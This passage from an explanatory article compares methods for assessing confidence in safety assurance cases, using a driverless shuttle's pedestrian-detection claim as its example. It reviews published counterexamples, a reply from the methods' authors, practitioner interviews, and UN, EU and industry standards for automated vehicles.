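| Where does it apply? | Pedestrian detection, at night, on wet roads |
| Why does it matter? | It could add 95 misses in 100,000 encounters |
| How will the team deal with it? | No service on wet nights until wet-road tests are complete; look again after any change to the headlamps or camera |

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies and left user studies to future work. The last entry is particularly useful for a doubt about states, because a doubt that was negligible on one route may be significant on another. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing doubts by how likely each is to be justified, how much it affects the argument's logic and confidence in its top claim, and how much effort it would take to resolve. By those criteria, the wet-road tests should come well before the missing date.

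## Can reviewers follow and trust these representations?

A reviewer can read a card about wet roads in a minute and decide whether the worry is reasonable. A confidence figure for the top claim is harder to judge, because its value depends on the method used to produce it. In 2016, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve such methods from fifteen papers, looking for evidence that they work. Five used Bayesian networks, one used a weighted average, and six used Dempster-Shafer theory, subjective logic or a related theory.

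The papers usually supported their method with one example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten of these examples, then changed the details while keeping the original weights and rules where they could. For nine of the methods, they found a version with an implausible result. The study can't rule out the same problem in the other three, because two of those papers had no worked example to reproduce and the example in the third was a poor basis for variations. A journal version of the study followed in 2017.

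### A failed proof that hardly matters

One counterexample uses a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and others, which rates evidence as partly sufficient, partly insufficient and partly uncertain. The system has 21 hazards. Its developers have formally proved that 20 of them can't occur, and each proof scores 0.80 for "sufficient". For the last hazard, a fault tree and some tests together score 0.815. The method then averages the hazards' scores with equal weights, as Ayoub and others did in their example.

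Now suppose someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover, so one of the proofs is worthless and its score falls to 0.05:

```
all evidence good:     (20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21          = 0.801
one proof worthless:   (19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21   = 0.765
```

Ayoub and others rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument still passes, although nobody has shown that one of the hazards can't occur. In another version, all the proofs are valid but operating experience shows the last hazard occurring far more often than the developers claim. That argument also passes, with a score of 0.777.

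Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve methods could mask missing or contrary evidence in this way. They don't think the flaw is necessarily fatal, but they warn that analysts might use a good overall score to justify not investigating a bad result.

Three methods also gave different answers when analysts grouped the same hazards differently. Graydon and Holloway merged the first 19 hazards of the example into one and reported that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They got that figure by adding the values for three hazards and dividing by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of 0.075, so the merged argument would also pass the test, contrary to their conclusion. Their objection holds in a weaker form, because a fall of 0.21 is still large when neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

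Lighting states are just as easy to regroup. The earlier confidence figures were 0.99 for daylight, 0.95 for night and 0.20 for low sun, and their equally weighted average is 71%. If the engineers split daylight into ten hours, each at 0.99, the average rises to 92%. Weighting by share of encounters avoids this, because the ten hours together still make up 70% of encounters and the result stays at 94%. But the papers that averaged over hazards used equal weights in their examples and gave no other guidance.

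Another counterexample targets a Bayesian network that describes how often failures occur and how severe they are, but not which severity goes with which frequency. A similar network for the shuttle would list the three shares of encounters and the three miss rates separately, without matching them. It would be identical for a second shuttle that misses 1 in 100 pedestrians in daylight and 1 in 10,000 in low sun. The second shuttle would miss 7.3 in 1,000 pedestrians overall, about nine times as many as the first.

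### Thirty-one students and twenty-one experts

Graydon and Holloway knew of only two attempts to test any of the twelve methods on people. In one, Cyra and Górski gave short arguments to 31 Master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on the subject. Each student received ratings for the premises and had to rate the conclusion. Each rating combined a decision on a four-level scale, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", with confidence in that decision on a six-level scale.

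When students assessed the same conclusion twice, their two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 levels, depending on the scale and the type of argument. The method's result differed from a student's rating by 0.66 to 1.10 levels, about as much as a student's two ratings differed from each other.

Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but see two main weaknesses. Cyra and Górski used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to test it, and don't mention holding any back. A few students assessing five arguments of each type may not represent professionals assessing real safety cases. Agreement with the students also doesn't show that the method is accurate, because if they overlooked shared causes, a method tuned to their answers would too. The experiment is more informative about human reviewers, who may change a rating by a whole level when they see the same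 argument again.

In the other test, Nair and others presented their method to 21 safety experts and surveyed them on whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts had just watched the presentation and may have given the answer they thought the presenters wanted. They also had no data on the method's accuracy, so the survey measured how convincing the method sounded.

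### What the reply answers

Bloomfield and Rushby published a reply in December 2025, along with their newer rules for combining confidence. Their main defence is that assessors must accept every subclaim as true before they calculate anything. An assessor who knew about the worthless proof would reject the claim it supports, and the assessment would stop until someone fixed the problem.

This deals with the counterexample as stated. But Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their rules, like most others, are "not particularly sensitive" to one weak subclaim among many. Assessors guard against this by judging whether each subclaim is true, which is hard in doubtful cases. Suppose 20 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 70%. If the assessors accept the weak one as true, an equally weighted average gives 94%, almost the same as without it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such weak spots to show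 in the numbers, and they can, provided the reviewer looks at the figure for each subclaim as well as the overall figure.

They call the objection about grouping contrived because an argument usually divides along natural lines. They add that if engineers split one test campaign into ten, each part will give less confidence, so the total won't change wildly. The shuttle's figures don't support this. With a flat prior, 3,000 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000, but 300 encounters give only 26%. If the argument has one other subclaim, at 50%, the split lowers the equally weighted average from 72.5% to 28%, or to 38% if the ten parts share the original campaign's weight. Some of the fall is reasonable, since ten separate claims are harder to support than one, but the total still depends heavily on the grouping.

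Their answer to a third objection is more convincing. In a Bayesian-network method from 2012, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side claim and multiply confidence in safety by confidence in that claim. The result would fall from 89.9% to about 0.1%, if the assessors hadn't already rejected the argument.

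Better formulas meet only part of the criticism, because Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that the figures are trustworthy. They suggested three kinds of study:

- Several people apply a method to the same argument, to see whether they get similar results. (This is necessary but not enough, since a method that always reports "medium" would pass.)
- Several people write their own arguments for the same system, to see whether acceptable arguments get similar confidence.
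- Researchers compare past confidence figures with later accidents and incidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby report no such study. They hope that simple calculations, used alongside reviews and logical checks, will allay the doubts. But their order of work also creates a need to test how reliably assessors can tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

The comparison with accidents would be the most informative study and the hardest to do. If assessors had given 95% confidence to 60 top claims and were well calibrated, about three of the claims should be false. Nine false claims would be strong evidence of overconfidence. With only 20 claims, we would expect about one to be false, and three could well be bad luck. Researchers would therefore need access to many arguments, which companies usually keep confidential, and enough operating experience to find out which claims were false.

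### What practitioners do

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases for an average of 16 years. All had used some form of review, twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only five described checking the argument step by step to see whether each conclusion follows. A reviewer would need to do this to catch most of the errors described so far.

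Two of the 19 participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and the rest had no opinion or an unclear one. Eleven of the thirteen knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system, so their opinion is mostly about whether the methods look worth trying. One participant argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too.

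The participant with a positive opinion had used a Bayesian method that starts from an arbitrary figure and asks experts to react to it. This makes the experts' job easier, but they may stay too close to that figure.

The most common barrier to assessing confidence was extra work, which 13 participants mentioned. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance and ten found results hard to interpret. They don't know whether a result of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system, or whether 0.87 would be. Only six had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the system.

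The preferred methods had problems too. One participant thought people put too much trust in peer review. Users of defeaters didn't know when to stop looking for more, and some worried that leaving resolved doubts in the diagram would invite undue criticism. Still, one participant's organisation found about 25 new problems the first time it systematically doubted its own argument, and roughly half were hard to fix. That is better evidence of usefulness than an opinion, but it is one person's account and doesn't show how many problems remained.

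Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had used written narratives. A method that needs a diagram would therefore suit many of them, but it may not fit every safety case they receive. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. A 2012 survey found that practitioners rarely used graphical notations such as GSN.

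### Words can mislead too

Readers can still misunderstand uncertainty when it is expressed in words instead of numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, however, engineers had used words to express serious concerns about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that were far too optimistic.

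Hafver and colleagues allow only the values "true", "false" and "uncertain", to avoid false precision. A claim at the bottom of the argument counts as true or false if the evidence points consistently in one direction, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from a trusted source using sound methods. The assessor can treat a claim that fails any of these tests as an assumption, but only if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. Otherwise, both that claim and the top claim are "uncertain".

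A reviewer can check each of those decisions without any mathematics, but all uncertainties look equally serious. The shuttle's top claim is "uncertain" whether nobody has verified the source of the braking report or nobody has tested the shuttle in low sun. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think developers should resolve every uncertainty before anyone accepts the argument. They haven't yet tested the approach on real cases.

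### The burden on the shuttle's reviewers

The table compares the methods on the claim about detecting pedestrians. The third column gives the number of inputs for n states, for the three lighting states, and for the 24 combinations of lighting, camera, road and supervisor.

| Method | What people must supply | Inputs (3 states; 24 states) | What a reviewer can check by hand | Error that is easiest to miss |
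|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state | An assumption and a test result | 2 for any n | Whether each claim follows | A dangerous state outside the assumption |
| Named states | A test result per state, and a claim that the list is complete | n + 1 (4; 25) | The argument for each state | A gap between states, such as dusk |
| Probabilities on states | Shares of encounters and miss rates | 2n − 1 (5; 47) | The weighted average | Shares counted in the wrong season |
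| Belief state updated in operation | Transition probabilities, alarm rates and miss rates | n² + n (12; 600) | One update after one alarm | Many alarms with a single cause, such as dirt |
| Ranges | The lowest and highest value of each share and miss rate | 4n (12; 96) | The worst case, if there are few ranges | A true value outside its range |
| Conservative Bayesian inference on the overall miss rate | Prior confidence, an engineering target and the length of a test without misses | 3 for any n | The final formula | A different mix of lighting in service |
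| Rules for combining confidence | Confidence in each state's claim, weights, and confidence in the side claim | 2n (6; 48) | The arithmetic of each step | An average used for a claim about every state |
| Bayesian network with a full table | Confidence in each state's claim, and a probability for every combination | n + 2ⁿ (11; 16.8 million) | One small table | A wrong entry, or a shared cause with no arrow |
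| Subjective logic | For each state, an opinion on the evidence and two on the step from it to the claim | 3n opinions (9; 72) | One operation at a time | A base rate that turns ignorance into confidence |
| Quantum-inspired nodes | A belief for each alternative | n (3; 24) | Whether the beliefs add up to one | Alternatives that can both be true |
| List of doubts | Doubts, replies, and reasons for accepting any that remain | No fixed number | Each doubt and its reply | The doubt that nobody wrote down |

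Nobody would fill in 16.8 million probabilities. Hobbs and Lloyd's shortcut reduces the total to 8 numbers for three states and 50 for 24, but the reviewer must also accept the assumption behind it. The Dempster-Shafer method that needs four values for each item of evidence needs three more for the claim the evidence supports, for a total of 15 values with three states and 99 with 24.

The number of inputs only roughly indicates how much work a representation takes. Measuring a single miss rate may take thousands of test encounters, while an expert can supply an opinion in a minute. But a reviewer can examine the test log behind a miss rate, whereas an expert's 0.80 may rest only on the expert's judgment. A belief state is therefore easier to review than its 12 inputs suggest if the engineers measured all of them, and subjective logic is harder to review than its nine opinions suggest if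 those opinions are guesses.

Even a perfect check of the arithmetic would miss most of the errors in the last column. To find them, a reviewer has to know what the numbers refer to and what the engineers left out.

The arithmetic can also be wrong, even in short examples by specialists. Graydon and Holloway divided by 21 instead of 3, and the results of Bloomfield and Rushby's network for software testing don't follow from its printed table. When Graydon and Holloway repeated the original example by Ayoub and others, they found that the published total had apparently been calculated with an input from a different case. They couldn't repeat Cyra and Górski's calculations by hand because the papers left out some of the functions, so they had to borrow the software. These errors are too few to estimate an error rate, but each was in an example that fits on a page or two. Reviewers of a full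 safety case would need the inputs in a form that lets them rerun the calculation.

### What standards and regulators ask for

One interviewed practitioner imagined telling a regulator that there was 86% confidence in a system's safety, and expected the regulator to ask how they had proved it. Another complained that standards require people to write a case but give no method for assessing confidence in it.

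The scope of the current edition of UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, includes both building and evaluating a safety argument (UL, 2023). Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that the first edition focused on the quality of the argument and was not a test. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, as Hafver and colleagues quote it, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, a definition that includes no number.

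ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades items by risk from D, the most demanding level, down to A. Bloomfield and Rushby think numerical estimates could show how much confidence developers lose when they relax the evidence for a less risky item. Comparing two confidence figures requires less accuracy than deciding whether to deploy, because an error that affects both figures equally does little harm to the comparison.

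The UN regulation for driverless vehicles still needs formal adoption after the vote in June. On July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified countries that the draft will count as adopted, and take effect at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A parallel Global Technical Regulation gives countries a text they can put into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists its main demands as a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. China told the UN working party that its own national rules follow the draft but add more detailed provisions.

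Neither text seems to make approval depend on one universal figure. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance metric. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that both texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. In November, the working party submitted guidance on evidence and how to structure the safety case.

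Manufacturers may still have to produce numbers of their own. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* reads the UN regulation as requiring them to show how much of the operational design domain their tests cover, with documented metrics and targets. Foretellix sells software for this purpose, so it has an interest in a strict reading. A coverage figure would depend on what the engineers count. If they tested the shuttle only in daylight and at night, they would cover two of the three lighting states and 95% of encounters, but only 39% of expected misses.

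The rules could also help engineers improve their figures over time. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the UN draft requires vehicles to record safety-relevant performance data. If the shuttle's records included the lighting, its engineers could count how often low sun occurs instead of guessing "between 2% and 10%".

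Under the European Commission's regulation on automated vehicles, as published in 2022, a risk is unreasonable if the overall danger to passengers and other road users is greater than with a human driver providing a similar service in similar situations. The comparison covers only the conditions the vehicle is designed for. The application form has entries for the manufacturer's acceptance criteria and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

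The definition can be read in two ways when a vehicle's risk varies between states. Suppose human drivers on the shuttle's route fail to notice 0.5 in 1,000 pedestrians in daylight, 2 at night and 4 in low sun, or 1.05 in 1,000 on average. The shuttle misses 0.82 in 1,000 overall, so it does better than people if the definition compares overall rates. If the definition compares each state separately, the shuttle fails, because in low sun it misses 10 in 1,000, two and a half times as many as human drivers.
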